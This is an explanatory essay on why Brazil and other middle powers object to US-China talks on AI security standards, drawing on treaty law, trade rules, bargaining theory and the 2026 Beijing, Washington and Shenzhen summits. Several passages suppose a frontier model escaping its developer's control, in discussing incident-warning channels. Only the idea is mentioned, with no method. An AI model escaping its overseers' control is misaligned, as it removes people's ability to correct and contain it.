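# Why Brazil and other middle powers fear exclusion from great-power talks on AI security standards

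## What Brazil is worried about

Brazil and several other countries object to the prospect of the United States and China deciding alone how the world may build, guard and share advanced artificial intelligence (AI). In 2026 the two governments opened talks on the risks of such AI, and the US Treasury Secretary said that American practices would be rolled out to the world. Brazil had no part in writing those practices. Like India, Canada and Indonesia, Brazil is a *middle power*, a state with regional weight and diplomatic reach that cannot set world rules alone. A *great power* can shape world rules by its own decisions. In AI, the great powers are the United States and China. If they reach an agreement, Brazil will be a *third country*, a state that is not a party to the agreement but may be affected by it.

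### The statements after Shenzhen

In November 2026 Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen, China, around a summit of APEC, the forum of Pacific economies. On 24 November Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, received 14 new ambassadors in Brasília and told them that the world "is bigger than the three". He did not name the three countries, as TNOnline's *'Inação das grandes potências tem sido fator de instabilidade', diz Lula* noted, but he clearly meant the United States, China and Russia. Lula said that both the action and the inaction of the great powers had made the world less stable, and that the United Nations has 193 members with an equal right to sovereignty and development.

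Folha de Pernambuco's *Lula lamenta falta de acordo na COP31 e pede união* reports that Lula welcomed the meeting itself, calling it positive that permanent members of the UN Security Council, the five states with a veto, should meet and take up their responsibilities. He was thinking of wars and their effect on fuel and fertiliser prices. According to Correio Braziliense's *Lula defende investimentos verdes e cobra cooperação internacional* (2026), AI came up at the same ceremony only as a field in which Brazil has potential, alongside semiconductors and renewable power. So "bigger than the three" is a statement about who gets to decide things in general, and it would be a stretch to cite it as one about AI rules.

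Lula's adviser Celso Amorim, who was foreign minister in his first two terms, made the link to AI. Amorim does not run the foreign ministry now, but Correio Braziliense's *'Tentativas de intervenção na eleições podem ter efeito contrário', diz Celso Amorim* (2026) described him in June as one of the most influential voices in the government's foreign policy. Lula listens to him on relations with Washington and Beijing, the regulation of big technology companies and the contest over critical minerals.

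After Lula's re-election, Amorim gave an interview to the Spanish newspaper El País, which the Russian outlet Pravda.ru summarised in Portuguese. Amorim warned that the United States, China and Russia might redraw the political map and divide the world into spheres of influence, regions in which one great power expects the other states to defer to it. He considered dialogue among the three indispensable for ending conflicts such as the war in Ukraine, but would not accept a closed-door bargain that ignored everyone else's interests. That last point is Pravda.ru's paraphrase and may not reflect his exact words, but the general position fits with Lula's. A second Pravda.ru summary, *Celso Amorim afirma que vitória de Lula deve forçar Trump a recalibrar*, also says that Amorim welcomed the three leaders' talks but feared they would reorganise the world without consulting smaller nations.

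Amorim was blunter about technology. The United States restricts Brazil's access to advanced chips as part of its contest with China. He complained that Brazil was suffering because of matters it was not even involved in, and said, "We will find alternatives."

The three leaders may have settled very little at the summit. Juan Archibaldo Lanús, a former Argentine ambassador interviewed in Perfil's *Exsecretario de Relaciones Exteriores*, dismissed it as much noise and little substance, a very short meeting of three people speaking three languages. When his interviewer asked whether the leaders might have settled a good deal without announcing it, Lanús called that a very good question and could not answer it. Outsiders cannot easily tell an empty summit from a secret bargain, which is a reason to want more openness but not evidence that a bargain exists. *Shenzhen*, an article in the Argentine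 newspaper La Gaceta, also judged the concrete results modest. It located the risk for Latin America in the example set by great powers negotiating above the multilateral institutions.

### An older suspicion

Lula and Amorim held these views well before Shenzhen. Opening the UN General Assembly's debate on 22 September 2026, Lula urged respect for the sovereignty of Latin American and Caribbean countries and opposed dividing the world into spheres of influence. He said Brazil "does not fit in anyone's backyard". *Lula advierte de crisis de credibilidad de ONU y pide multilateralismo* (2026), a report by the Chinese state agency Xinhua, quoted the line in full. In the same speech he praised a peace initiative on Ukraine that Brazil had launched with China, so Brazil evidently doesn't object to small groups that include it.

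Early in Trump's second term, Amorim explained the suspicion in an interview published by Gazeta as *'EUA têm que nos respeitar e não podem nos tratar como quintal'*. He argued that Trump sees the multilateral system as contrary to American interests and so has moved every question into bilateral bargaining, where the United States is obviously the stronger side. Amorim therefore called a multilateral forum "absolutely fundamental" for developing countries in trade, and he expected the same to hold in other areas.

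This argument needs some adjustment to apply to AI. Amorim was describing talks between Washington and a weaker partner, in which Brazil takes part but gets bad terms because it has little to bargain with. Washington and Beijing are much closer in strength, and Brazil has no part in their talks. The terms they agree on may be written without Brazil in mind, and could harm it, help it or make no difference to it.

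The distrust grew in June 2026, after Washington had designated two Brazilian criminal organisations, the PCC and the CV, as terrorist entities. Amorim told BBC News Brasil, in the interview that Correio Braziliense republished, that Brazil did not want the designation to become a pretext for economic, financial or military intervention. The episode was unrelated to AI, but it probably helps explain why Brasília is wary of rules that Washington labels "security".

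### What the rules would govern

In this dispute, *AI security standards* are rules on testing, protecting and releasing the most capable AI models, on who may use them, and on reporting serious incidents. A government might require a developer to test whether a model can help someone build a weapon, to protect the model from theft, or to refuse service to certain customers abroad.

Such rules are easy to confuse with the technical standards of bodies like the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which has published one on managing AI systems in an organisation. ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or a contract makes them compulsory. Brazil belongs to ISO through its national standards body, ABNT, and can vote on drafts. Complaints about exclusion are therefore much weaker there. The complaints are about rules that governments can enforce through licences, penalties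 or a refusal to supply, and that Brazil cannot vote on.

The rules aim chiefly at *frontier models*, the most capable models at a given time. Most companies that build them keep the model on their own computers and sell access, so they can cut a customer off. The developer of an *open-weight model* instead publishes its trained parameters, the numbers that make the model work, and anyone with enough computers can run it. The developer has no practical way to recall the parameters once they are out, which appeals strongly to countries worried about losing access but is the main objection for people worried about misuse.

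The United States and China dominate the supply of advanced AI models and computing power. Stanford University's AI Index counted 40 notable models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from Chinese ones and three from the whole of Europe. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three quarters of the computing performance in the large AI clusters it had identified, and China about 15%. Those shares are rough because Epoch's list covered only a fraction of the world's AI computing. Both counts are more than a year old, but the order of the top two has not changed since. American companies sell the strongest models, and Chinese companies publish the strongest open-weight ones.

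Brazil has not produced a frontier model. It has minerals, a large share of renewable electricity and a sizeable home market, and its government wants to stop exporting mainly raw materials. According to Pravda.ru, Amorim told El País that Brazil gives priority to AI built on open systems so that it depends less on foreign suppliers. Rivalry between the United States and China helps Brazil, because a country that cannot buy from one side can try the other, or download what the other has published. An agreement between them to limit the release of open-weight models would weaken the alternative Amorim has in mind. Such an agreement is conjecture, but the possibility shows why better relations between Washington and Beijing would not necessarily be good for Brazil.

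### Three complaints

Brazilian officials and commentators tend to treat three grievances as one: that Brazil has no say, that it may lose access to technology, and that it may have to follow rules that suit somebody else. Each can occur without the others, and a remedy for one may not resolve the rest.

**Having no say** is a complaint about procedure, so it holds even if the resulting rule is good. If the United States and China agreed to warn each other whenever a frontier model escaped its developer's control, Brazil would probably be safer, but it would have had no part in deciding what counts as an escape or whether anyone else should get the warning. Lula's remark about 193 countries is an example of this complaint.

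The obvious reply is that forums in which everyone has a say often fail to decide anything. Lula himself gave the example of COP31 in his speech. The UN climate conference in Antalya had just ended without a general agreement, the first to do so since Copenhagen in 2009. In an interview about that failure, Exame's *Da COP31 ao minilateralismo* (2026), the Brazilian political scientist Maurício Santoro discussed the rise of *minilateralism*, in which small coalitions of like-minded states settle particular questions instead of taking them to universal forums that work by consensus. Santoro granted that some of these arrangements are substantial, but he fears that the world will break up into rigid rival blocs, as Europe did before the First World War.

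The case for negotiating in small groups looks stronger for AI than for climate. Very few countries build frontier models, while nearly all emit greenhouse gases, and an agreement between the two leading states would cover most of the AI developers that matter. Lula and Amorim already accept similar reasoning about war, since both want the states with the largest arsenals to talk. They can still fairly ask that the talks be transparent and that other countries be heard before a rule applies to them.

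**Losing access** is a complaint about the supply of chips and models, and it does not depend on any agreement between Washington and Beijing. Amorim objected to chip restrictions that the United States adopted because of China and can change by itself. A seat in the US-China talks would not necessarily bring Brazil more chips, and open access to chips and models would not give it any influence over the rules. A government could reasonably care about supply but not much about procedure, or be ready to trade one for the other.

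A country can also lose access to AI after obtaining it. In a February 2026 article for Modern Diplomacy, *Caught in the AI crossfire*, Guilherme Schneider, a consultant on cybersecurity and digital governance, describes how this could happen. In his scenario, a Latin American country uses a foreign cloud company's AI to run its power grid, ports or soy exports. The systems work well, but the data and decision tools become subject to foreign law and company policy. Then a diplomatic dispute or sanctions interrupt updates or service, and food shipments stall.

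**Being held to rules that suit others** is a worry about the content of the standards. A Brazilian university may be unable to meet testing requirements designed for companies with billions of dollars in revenue. A list of dangerous uses drawn up in Washington or Beijing may leave out what worries Brazilians most. Schneider's example is a city that buys cameras, facial recognition and predictive policing software on generous credit from a Chinese or Western consortium. Officials present the purchase as modernisation. When residents later ask about false matches or discrimination, they learn that the code is a trade secret, and a city that presses the point risks losing its financing and technical support. The vendor's engineers have in effect decided what the police treat as a risk and how long they keep the data.

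In both of Schneider's hypothetical stories, the foreign rules arrive through a purchase contract rather than a treaty or an agreement between great powers. The problem would therefore exist even if Washington and Beijing had never spoken, and keeping them apart would not solve it. But a standard that only two governments have accepted could also reach a Brazilian city this way, without Brazil's consent, if the companies that sell there have to follow it.

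### Who else shares them

Schneider counts Brazil, Mexico, India and South Africa among the countries building their own AI strategies to avoid "technological vassalage" to either side, and sees Indonesia and Nigeria facing similar choices. They invest in local data infrastructure, models trained on local languages and law, and regulation that reflects their own norms. The countries use the same terms for some quite different positions.

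Mexico's manufacturing is part of North American supply chains. Schneider suggests that Mexico might integrate further while insisting on joint governance of critical data and models, which would mean bargaining with the United States more than resisting both great powers. India and Indonesia have large populations and many languages, so they have more to gain than most countries from domestic models and rules on where data may be stored. Canada, an American ally and G7 member, has less reason than Brazil to fear for its chip supply, and its main worry is more likely to be about having a say. Argentina is internally divided. Lanús deplores the bypassing of the United Nations and calls Brazil a twin brother, while President Javier Milei seeks advantage from his closeness to Trump and has personally insulted Lula.

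Brazil's interests tie it to both China and the United States. China took about 30% of Brazil's exports when Amorim spoke to the BBC in 2025, and he thought Brazil's diversified trade left it less exposed to American pressure than some other countries. Most of the advanced chips Brazil wants are American designs, while most of the open models it could run on them are Chinese.

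## How an agreement between two states can bind the rest

A treaty between the United States and China would place no legal duty on Brazil. The rule comes from the 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, which covers how states make, interpret and end treaties. Under Article 34, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a third state without that state's consent (United Nations, 1980). China and Brazil have both joined the convention. The United States signed but never ratified it, though it treats much of the convention as existing law.

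Under Article 35 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty can impose an obligation on a third state only if the parties intend it to and the third state expressly accepts in writing. Rights are easier to acquire, because Article 36 presumes that a state agrees to a benefit unless it indicates otherwise. If Washington and Beijing promised to warn every country about a model that had escaped its developer's control, and meant to give those countries a right to the warning, Brazil could claim that right without signing anything. Article 37 limits how freely the parties can revoke such rights and obligations.

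Article 38 leaves one way around consent, because a treaty rule can bind outsiders if it becomes custom. The International Law Commission, the UN body that studies and drafts international law, says custom requires a general practice and the acceptance of that practice as law. Just Security's *The 2018 Annual Report of the U.N. International Law Commission* explains that states must follow the practice out of a sense of legal right or obligation, and that it matters a great deal whether the "specially affected" states have taken part. Two countries that test their models only because it seems prudent have therefore not created custom. The United States and China would count as specially affected by a rule on frontier models, but Brazil could argue that a rule on who may buy access to those models specially affects buyers too. Brazil could also object while the rule was still forming, and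 under the usual doctrine it would be exempt if it kept objecting.

So the law protects Brazil fairly well against unwanted duties but much less against unwanted effects, since nothing in these articles stops a government from telling its own companies whom they may sell to. The talks might not even produce a treaty. Two governments can issue a joint statement and then each change its domestic rules, and Brazil would still feel the effects. These would come mainly through supply, market access, international standards and the technology itself.

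### Control of a scarce supply

In May 2018 Donald Trump took the United States out of the Iran nuclear agreement and reimposed sanctions. Many of the penalties applied to foreign firms, including some that might have no presence in the United States. They hurt largely because of the American position in the global financial network. France's finance minister, Bruno Le Maire, objected that the United States was not the "economic policeman of the planet". *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) uses the episode to introduce a theory of where this kind of power comes from.

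In Farrell and Newman's account, a bank joining a payment or messaging system prefers the one that other banks already use, so a few *hubs* end up handling most of the traffic. Businesses built these hubs for efficiency and profit, but a government with legal authority over a hub can use it for other purposes. It can collect the information that passes through, which Farrell and Newman call the *panopticon effect*, or limit and penalise others' use of the hub, which they call the *chokepoint effect*. Daniel Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, summarises the idea as an actor exploiting its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage over the others in it.

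Besides owning the hub, a government needs domestic laws and institutions that let it give the hub orders. Farrell and Newman compare two cases that differ on this point. In financial messaging, the United States and its allies could both extract information and cut countries off, if they agreed with one another. On the internet, the United States could extract information by itself but lacked the domestic institutions to demand that other states be cut off.

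Advanced AI has several plausible hubs: the companies that design and make the best chips, the large cloud companies, and the developers of frontier models. An agreement between two governments could reach a Brazilian laboratory through these hubs without anyone consulting Brazil's government. The two governments would agree on conditions, such as proof that the buyer guards its computers against theft, and each would write them into its own export or licensing law. Companies under those laws would then have to refuse customers who fail to meet the conditions, so the laboratory would have to comply or go without. None of this would breach Article 34. The American licence rule of 2026 already works through control of supply, and nuclear exporters have for decades coordinated their conditions of sale through guidelines that most buyers did not write.

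A simpler kind of leverage needs no hub. *International Power* (Liu and Yang, 2025) models trade between countries that may later fall into a dispute, and traces power to an imbalance in how much each depends on imports from the other. By that measure Brazil has some power, since it sells food and minerals that other countries want. But to get better terms on AI, it would have to threaten its own exporters' income, and the buyers might find new suppliers sooner than Brazil could find another source of chips.

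### Conditions of market access

A government with a large home market can decide what foreigners must do to sell there. Farrell and Newman distinguish this power from control of a hub, because it depends on the number and wealth of a country's customers rather than on the country's place in a network.

An agreement between two states might affect exporters in other countries directly. The Brazilian aircraft maker Embraer sells heavily in the United States, and American regulators could conceivably ask which AI models its engineers had used and how those models had been tested. Embraer would have to answer even if Brazilian law did not require it to. The conditions would reach most Brazilian companies through their suppliers instead, because Brazil buys far more advanced AI than it sells. A developer that has to change a model for its American or Chinese customers may find it cheaper to sell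 the changed model everywhere than to maintain a separate one for Brazil. A coalition such as Pax Silica, the US-led group on supply chains for AI, chips and critical minerals, could also in principle give its members better terms of access than it gives outsiders.

This pressure is weaker than a refusal to supply. The developer can still make a Brazilian version if enough Brazilians will pay for it, and a company that sells only at home can ignore the foreign rule. It is also the most ordinary of the four mechanisms, since Brazil imposes conditions on imports too and few people would call that unjust.

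### Adoption by international standards bodies

Technical standards are voluntary, but trade law gives governments a reason to follow them. Article 2.4 of the World Trade Organization's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* requires a member that needs a technical regulation to use the relevant international standard as a basis for it, unless that standard would be an "ineffective or inappropriate means" of achieving a legitimate objective. The agreement lists national security among these objectives. Under Article 2.5, a regulation that serves a listed objective and follows the international standard is presumed not to create an unnecessary obstacle to trade, although a complainant can try to prove otherwise.

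Suppose American and Chinese experts agree on a way to test whether a model helps people make weapons. They propose the test to a body such as ISO, where few other delegations come from countries that have built a frontier model and even fewer have a competing draft. ISO publishes the test as a standard. Brazil later decides to regulate products that contain such models and writes a different test, perhaps because the published one works badly in Portuguese. An exporter's government can then challenge the Brazilian test at the WTO.

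Article 2.6 requires members to play a full part in preparing standards "within the limits of their resources", which implies that a vote is worth less to a country that cannot pay experts to attend the meetings. Still, this mechanism gives outsiders the most protection. In a 2012 dispute over dolphin-safe labels on tuna, the WTO's Appellate Body held that a standard counts as international only if the body behind it is open to at least all WTO members. A text that Washington and Beijing wrote in private would fail that test until an open body adopted it. A standard can also help the weaker side. In 2002 Peru used one to defeat a European rule that barred Peruvian fish from being sold as sardines.

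The treaty is also limited to goods. A Brazilian hospital that queries a model running on a foreign company's computers is probably buying a service, and the WTO's rules on standards for services are weaker. Article 2.4 therefore matters more for chips, cameras and medical devices than for the models themselves.

### Technology with the rules built in

A country can also spread its rules by selling or giving away the technology that contains them. A Brazilian hospital that adopts a foreign model accepts the developer's decisions about which questions the model refuses, what records the company keeps and when it closes an account. Those decisions take effect in Brazil without Brazil passing a law. Similarly, in Guilherme Schneider's imaginary city, the camera vendor decided what the police treated as a risk.

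The Trump administration's July 2025 executive order on AI exports aimed to get the world to adopt American technologies, standards and governance models, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI at the UN Security Council. He offered to help partners build "sovereign AI ecosystems", though these would rely on American infrastructure. China argued for rules made by consensus in international bodies, which CSIS notes would also dilute American influence. But Chinese companies' open-weight models spread Chinese developers' choices wherever people download them.

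Switching to another system gets harder with time. Staff learn one system, programmers write software for it, and neighbouring agencies buy the same one so they can exchange files. Farrell and Newman observe that a challenger to an established network has to offer something better and persuade many users to move together. An open-weight model reduces this dependence somewhat, because its user can retrain it, but the next version will again come from abroad.

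This mechanism works without an agreement, and each great power can use it against the other. An agreement would matter if it made the two sets of built-in rules more alike, because a Brazilian buyer who disliked the American version would then gain little by choosing the Chinese one.

### Why a country may join an agreement that hurts it

In *Ruling the World* (2000), a book on European monetary union and the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), Lloyd Gruber argues that some states may join an international arrangement even though it leaves them worse off than before it existed, because the others can go ahead without them. He calls this *go-it-alone power*. Governments often defend an arrangement by pointing out that its members joined freely, but Gruber argues that this proves little.

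An invented example shows how it works. Higher numbers are better, and only their order within each column matters.

| Outcome | Brazil | The two great powers |
|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 5 | 5 |
| Rules written jointly with Brazil | 6 | 7 |
| Brazil joins rules written by the two powers | 3 | 8 |
| Brazil stays out of those rules | 1 | 6 |

With no agreement, Brazil keeps its choice of supplier and has a payoff of 5. Jointly written rules would raise this to 6, because Brazil would benefit from safer models and would have put its own concerns into the text. If the two powers write the rules for themselves and Brazil accepts them, its payoff is 3, because it keeps its supply but pays for tests that suit somebody else. If Brazil stays out, neither power sells to it on decent terms, and its payoff is 1.

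Once the powers put their rules into effect, Brazil can no longer get the 5 from playing two suppliers against each other, because both apply the same conditions. It can only join for 3 or stay out for 1, and any sensible government would join. American officials could then say truthfully that nobody forced Brazil to join and that leaving would make it worse off, even though Brazil would have been better off if the agreement had never existed. *Rationalist Approaches to International Cooperation* (Gruber 1999) argues that states can rationally take part in an arrangement even when they fully expect to lose in absolute terms compared with the earlier situation.

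The powers' column shows why Brazil can't simply refuse. They get 6 from an agreement without Brazil and 5 from no agreement, so they will go ahead whatever Brazil does. Since they expect Brazil to join and give them 8, they have no selfish reason to offer joint drafting, which gives them 7. If an agreement without Brazil were worth only 4 to them, they would do better to abandon it if Brazil refused, and Brazil would get 5. Brazil could then safely turn down the 3 it gets from joining, and the powers would have good reason to offer joint rules, which both sides prefer to no agreement. A middle power's influence therefore depends on how much its participation matters to the agreement. Brazil probably has little influence over rules on building frontier models, as it builds none. It may have rather more over rules on minerals or on where chips and data centres may go.

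Gruber's main trade example is NAFTA. *Power Politics and the Free Trade Bandwagon* (Gruber 1999) argues that the Mexican and Canadian governments agreed, without anyone bullying them, to an arrangement that they "genuinely, and intensely, disliked". The United States and Canada had had a free-trade agreement since 1989, so Mexican firms were competing for American customers on worse terms than Canadian firms. Mexico could not return to the conditions of 1988 by staying out of NAFTA.

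One can doubt this reading of NAFTA, since Mexico's president asked for the talks and presented them as an opportunity. But a government that joins to avoid the losses of exclusion behaves much like one that joins to improve on the old situation, so accession proves neither harm nor benefit. Telling the cases apart requires knowing whether the government would bring back the old situation if it could, and governments seldom discuss that just after signing an agreement. Rosecrance (2001), in *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, praised Gruber's insight into why states join but did not accept it as an explanation for the growing number and strength of international institutions.

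Gruber's later *Power politics and the institutionalization of international relations* (2004) gives extra weight in the design of an institution to the preferences of two kinds of state, those least unhappy with having no institution and those able to remove that option for everybody. The United States and China may fit both descriptions. Brazil was also quite comfortable without an agreement, but only as long as those powers left that situation in place.

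### Agreement among the largest economies

The payoff table assumes that rules agreed by the great powers will take hold. Drezner's *All Politics Is Global* offers evidence that they usually do. It examines the internet, finance, genetically modified (GM) food and medicine patents, and concludes that global regulation works when the governments with the largest markets agree and is fragmented or ineffective when they do not. In *The Persistent Power of the State in the Global Economy*, an essay on the book, Drezner called a great-power concert "necessary and sufficient" for effective global governance.

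Finance is the closest parallel to the AI talks. After the crises of the 1990s, the United States and the European Union wanted stricter financial rules, which banks in developing countries would find costly to meet. The two powers settled the standards in small clubs such as the Financial Stability Forum because larger international financial bodies had a strong habit of deciding by consensus. Weaker states can block a decision in a universal body, but as Drezner points out, powerful states can take the question elsewhere. The United States did so again after developing countries won a public health exception to patent rules in 2001, signing bilateral trade agreements with stricter terms.

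Ann Florini, who then ran a research centre on globalisation in Singapore, disputed this in a reply to Drezner. She thought it absurd to plan for a century of American and European rule-making while China and India were rising. That prediction has held up well, although it changes the list of great powers more than it changes the theory. She also argued that the campaign over AIDS medicines changed what drug companies did, whatever the formal rules said. Merck cut its prices so far that Brazil saved millions of dollars compared with making the drugs itself. This objection is more damaging, because a theory that looks only at who writes the rules would miss such changes.

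For AI, it is easier to believe that an agreement between the two powers is necessary than that it is sufficient. If either power stayed out, its companies could supply everyone who disliked the rules. But even an agreement between both would not recall the open-weight models already on computers in São Paulo, so it would control new releases much better than old ones. The two powers may also soften the terms as outsiders complain. *The Cooptation Dilemma* (Heinkelmann-Wild et al., 2024) describes how, in the trade system, the United States created exclusive institutions, the excluded states contested them, and the United States then let those states in. It lost some control by including them, and is now increasingly returning to more exclusive arrangements.

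### When outsiders can refuse

This argument is weaker if Brazil can get good models and chips from a producer outside the agreement. Staying out might then be worth 4 instead of 1, and Brazil would no longer join for 3. Farrell and Newman exclude from their argument commodities that have many suppliers and need no network infrastructure. Brazil has turned to another supplier before. In 2007, after failing to get the price it wanted for Merck's AIDS drug efavirenz, it overrode the patent and imported generic versions from India. A second-best supplier would save Brazil from having to accept the rules, but the agreement would still leave it worse off, with 4 instead of 5. In AI, the most likely rival supplier is also the other party to the agreement.

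The powers may also fail to agree, or agree and then cheat. The United States and the European Union never reconciled their rules on GM food because farmers, biotechnology firms and consumers on each side had too much at stake in the existing rules. The rest of the world, as Drezner recounts, split between the two. An AI agreement would face a similar strain, since each government would be asking its companies to turn away customers whom the other side's companies might quietly accept. Chinese developers that win users by publishing their models would lose more from a limit on open release than American developers that sell access, so Beijing would have more reason to resist one. Such disagreement would preserve Brazil's choice of supplier, though Brazil might have to satisfy two sets of rules to trade with both.

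Finally, the rules may be too vague to enforce. In Cato Unbound's *Globalization and Global Governance* (2007), the law professor Kal Raustiala uses Drezner's term "sham standards" for international rules so loose and ambiguous that they have no real effect. A promise to release powerful models "responsibly" would change little in Brazil if no one had to define the word. But if an export official had to apply that promise to a licence request, the official would have to decide what "responsibly" meant, and the Brazilian buyer would have to meet that definition.

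## The US-China talks on AI in 2026

American and Chinese leaders discussed AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. By late November their governments had agreed to hold a dialogue and to set up a channel for warning each other about incidents. The Americans also reported an understanding that humans would stay involved in military decisions. Nobody had publicly defined "incident", "involved" or most of the other terms an official would need to apply these promises to, for example, a Brazilian buyer.

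US and Chinese officials had already met for talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* describes the two years that followed as a freeze. According to MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the Geneva conversation drifted towards politics and trade because the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials.

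### Beijing in May

Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. On 14 May his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told the American broadcaster CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol of best practices to keep non-state actors, such as criminal and terrorist groups, from exploiting the most powerful models. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026), a Reuters report, attributes the timing to Mythos, a model developed by the American company Anthropic that had exposed major weaknesses in software. Banks were hurrying to fix the weaknesses in their own software before attackers found them.

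In the same interview, Bessent said that the United States would "put in" its own best practices and values "and then roll those out to the world". The Sun Daily's *US and China discuss AI guardrails in Beijing talks* (2026) carried nearly the same words that day, so the quotation is sound. The context is less clear, because Lawder presented the sentence as a comment on the AI models themselves, while The Sun Daily took Bessent to mean that American practices would determine the way forward on AI more generally.

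On either reading, the practices are American. Bessent did not say that Washington and Beijing would write rules together for everyone else, and he did not explain how the roll-out would work. He may have meant a condition on exports, or just that American companies would sell models abroad with American safeguards already in them.

The Chinese government was even vaguer. On 19 May a Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, confirmed that the two presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments on AI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that the "two leading AI powers" needed to improve the governance of AI for the common welfare, but reports no comment from him on a protocol or non-state actors. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* noted that the White House had not yet formally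 announced the dialogue. The public record therefore consisted mainly of an American television interview and a Chinese answer at a press briefing.

Bessent thought talks could start within four to eight weeks. In late July, officials were still arranging them for September, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

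No third country took part in the Beijing summit. Elon Musk, Tim Cook and Jensen Huang, who then ran the chip designer Nvidia, travelled with Trump and so got closer to the talks than any middle power did. But they did not negotiate either, as Muhammad Amir points out in *The Wedding Photo in Beijing*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs. Amir likens the summit to a wedding between two great powers, with Australia somewhere at the back of the crowd.

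### New York and Washington in September

On 20 September Bessent met Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York. The United States proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Bessent wanted more transparency between "the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world", Sedensky (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*. China's state news agency said only that they had discussed issues "relating to AI". The talks lasted about eight hours, according to *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026) in the Indian newspaper The Tribune. They also covered tariffs and a new Board of Trade.

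Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. On the morning of their talks, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position. A few hours later, Xi stood beside him and said that both countries had the capability and the responsibility to keep AI under human control. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) contrasts Trump's public dismissal of new rules with his Treasury secretary's private diplomacy.

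Both governments issued lists of results, and the items on AI are almost identical. They set up a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and agreed to establish a communication channel for incidents. The United States calls it the Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue and says the next exchange will take place "by November 2026", according to the list reproduced in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China calls it the AI Dialogue and says the next exchange will take place "in November 2026", according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). Neither government listed the protocol against non-state actors that Bessent had announced in May.

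The White House also wrote that the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". China's Foreign Ministry did not confirm this, but said that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The term hardly matters to Brazil, but the episode is a reason to be careful with any agreement that only one of the two governments has announced.

The channel also needs a threshold for its use, which the two governments have not published. The Tribune compares the channel with the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. Those two governments knew what a nuclear incident was, but nobody has settled what counts as an AI incident or what each side would have to disclose.

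In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, expected the two sides to concentrate on incidents that do grave physical or economic damage, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that forces a hospital to close. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. That difference would affect what a government is willing to say, since reporting an accident means admitting a failure at home.

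Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said some groundwork was missing. Each government would first have to make its large AI companies report serious incidents to it, since it cannot warn anyone else about an escaped model it has not heard about. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and probably assign technical staff to the job.

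Neither list provides for warning a third country. That same week, leaders from 20 other countries and the European Union called for governments to report serious incidents to one another, but neither the United States nor China signed their declaration.

### New York and Shenzhen in November

Bessent gave the fullest description of the dialogue on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. He said the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command of the technology. According to Newsroom America's summary of the speech, *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), the incident channel would let either country promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its models.

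Testing before release is central to any AI security standard, so this speech comes closer to Brazil's concern than anything in the September lists. But Bessent described an expectation, and he spoke of exchanging methods rather than adopting common ones. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he warned against illusions about the two countries' differences. He published no test and no list of models to be tested.

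Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in any military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". He also said that competition between the two countries would not affect this understanding, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

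Bessent's phrases differ in scope. "Any military decisions" seems to include the choice of a drone's target, while "major military actions" might mean only the start of an offensive. A human could be "involved" by approving every strike, or by approving a plan beforehand and leaving the rest to the machine.

The Chinese account was more general. Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and always keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The report does not mention military decisions. On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) wrote in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

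Trump told reporters on 20 November that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us", which is the bilateral format that Brazil objects to. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of what the guardrails would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. He spoke to Fox News of "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and ruled out any that would destroy trillions of dollars of value. Frudd's *Bessent* (2026), a report for The Epoch Times, says the White House did not respond to a request for further comment.

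Vladimir Putin joined Trump and Xi afterwards, but the three agreed only to keep discussing nuclear risks. On AI, Lula's complaint that the world is "bigger than the three" therefore applies to two governments, the US and China. Unlike Brazil, several middle powers, including Canada and Indonesia, belong to APEC and so had a place at the wider summit, though not in the Trump-Xi meeting.

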